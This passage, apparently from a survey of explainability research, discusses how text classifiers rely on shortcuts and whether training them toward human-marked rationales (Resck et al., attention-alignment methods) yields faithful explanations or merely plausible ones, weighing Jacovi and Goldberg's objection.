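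UNMASK also found the fault that a related-word check is likely to miss. In a large collection of online comments, it found ten patterns that went with particular labels, six of which contained words for groups of people. Removing patterns together showed that both classifiers relied on all ten. A simpler search for single words that predict the label returned only insults, which a related-word check would accept.

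Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained the last layer of BERT on comments balanced for these patterns. They measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of eight groups. The lowest of these 16 accuracies rose from 59% to 72%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. Because these figures measure the classifier's decisions, they are better evidence that the fault was repaired than a more plausible explanation would be.

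UNMASK can find only patterns that can be expressed in a line of code, which excludes most matters of topic and style. Removing several patterns at once can make each look more influential than it is, and a rewrite always changes something else in the sentence. When people checked 100 accepted rewrites, 94 still had the right label. UNMASK also relies on a language model's judgment of what a task should depend on, so it still starts with human-like intuition, but it follows this with an experiment.

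### Training classifiers to have plausible reasons

A developer whose classifier keeps failing such checks might train it to use the words people consider good reasons. Resck, Raimundo and Poco (2024), in *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers*, measured what this costs. They trained classifiers on two goals at once:

total loss = w₁ × ordinary classification loss + w₂ × rationale loss, where w₁ + w₂ = 1

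A loss is a number that training tries to make small. For the rationale loss, the classifier sees only the words that annotators marked in a text, and then random selections of words from the same text. The loss is small if the marked words give the correct class a much higher raw score than the random ones do:

rationale loss = −ln [exp(score for marked words) ÷ sum of exp(score) over the marked words and the random selections]

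If the marked words score 2 and two random selections score 1 and 0.5, the fraction is 7.39 ÷ 11.76 = 0.63 and the loss is 0.46. If training raises the score for the marked words to 4, the loss falls to 0.08.

Resck and colleagues trained a series of classifiers with different weights and picked a good compromise for each model and dataset. The table compares the chosen classifiers with ones trained only to predict the label. Changes in accuracy and in the overlap between LIME's scores and the marked words are in percentage points. For both faithfulness measures, a positive change is an improvement.

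| Texts | Classifier | Accuracy | Overlap (AUPRC) | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | DistilBERT | −0.80 | +1.11 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| | BERT-Mini | −0.84 | +2.46 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| | Word weights | −9.35 | +6.96 | +0.13 | −0.10 |
| Film reviews | DistilBERT | −0.28 | +0.50 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.28 | +0.39 | 0.00 | −0.02 |
| | Word weights | +0.56 | +0.85 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
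| Tweets | DistilBERT | +0.09 | +1.32 | +0.05 | 0.00 |
| | BERT-Mini | +0.37 | +0.64 | +0.06 | +0.01 |
| | Word weights | +0.24 | +0.40 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

("Word weights" is a logistic regression on word frequencies.)

In most cases, accuracy barely falls and overlap barely improves. The one large improvement in overlap lowered accuracy by more than nine points, in a classifier that gave ordinary classification a weight of only 0.002. The researchers also chose the compromises using results on the test data, which makes the compromises look slightly better than they would on new texts.

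Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. People sometimes explain things to persuade, but someone who asks a classifier for an explanation wants to know how it reached its decision, not to be persuaded that the decision was right. In Jacovi and Goldberg's view, a system designed to give plausible explanations therefore serves a goal that conflicts with its user's, and when it is wrong, the result is closer to a lie than to an honest mistake. They conclude that pursuing plausibility is an ethical issue.

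Resck and colleagues reply that they never train the explanation method. They change how the classifier decides, and LIME then explains the changed classifier. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a case in which a component learns to highlight "disappointed" while the decision depends on "Iran". The reply is a fair answer to that case because nothing trains LIME to hide "Iran".

But the reply assumes that the training changes what the classifier bases its predictions on, and the evidence for that is mixed. Sufficiency measures whether the classifier keeps its prediction when it is given only a few important words. It improved, but the training consisted largely of giving the classifier such inputs. Comprehensiveness mostly got slightly worse, so deleting the top words affected the prediction a little less than before. A classifier can learn to respond to "disappointed" when given that word by itself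 and still use "Iran" when given the full review. The rationale training also adjusted only the final layer of the neural networks, and the researchers leave it to future work to test whether the method removes shortcuts.

The objection is stronger when developers train the explanation itself. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* trains a classifier's attention weights to favour the marked words, then presents those weights as the explanation. Raising the strength of this training from zero to its maximum increased the IoU-F1 overlap score from 0.019 to 0.572. At the chosen setting, comprehensiveness was 0.417, lower than for LIME explanations of an earlier hate-speech classifier. The overlap score shows that the training changed the weights as intended, but it doesn't show what decided the prediction, which is what a reader wants to know.

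*Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) reports a more favourable result. A RoBERTa classifier trained with human marks beat ordinary BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on accuracy and every measure of overlap, and the classifiers ranked in the same order with integrated gradients and SHAP. Because the training targeted attention weights rather than either of these methods, a real change in the classifier is more likely. Still, a filter can give more weight to the marked insults while still giving some to the name of a group.

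TOKI could not distinguish these outcomes, because training of this kind puts more related words in explanations whether or not the shortcut remains. Jacovi and Goldberg show that the positions of the words in an explanation can also carry information. They studied systems in which one component selects words and another predicts the class from them. A separate network, given only the positions of the selected words, could guess the predicted topic of a news article up to 42% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. For film reviews it reached 69%, compared with 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the systems used the positions, but a check based only on the words could not detect it if they did.

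Developers who train for plausibility therefore need a test the training did not target. They can plant a shortcut and check whether the new classifier still follows it, or compare accuracy on texts from another source. Resck and colleagues report that their method can improve performance on such texts. This result supports their case better than the overlap scores do.
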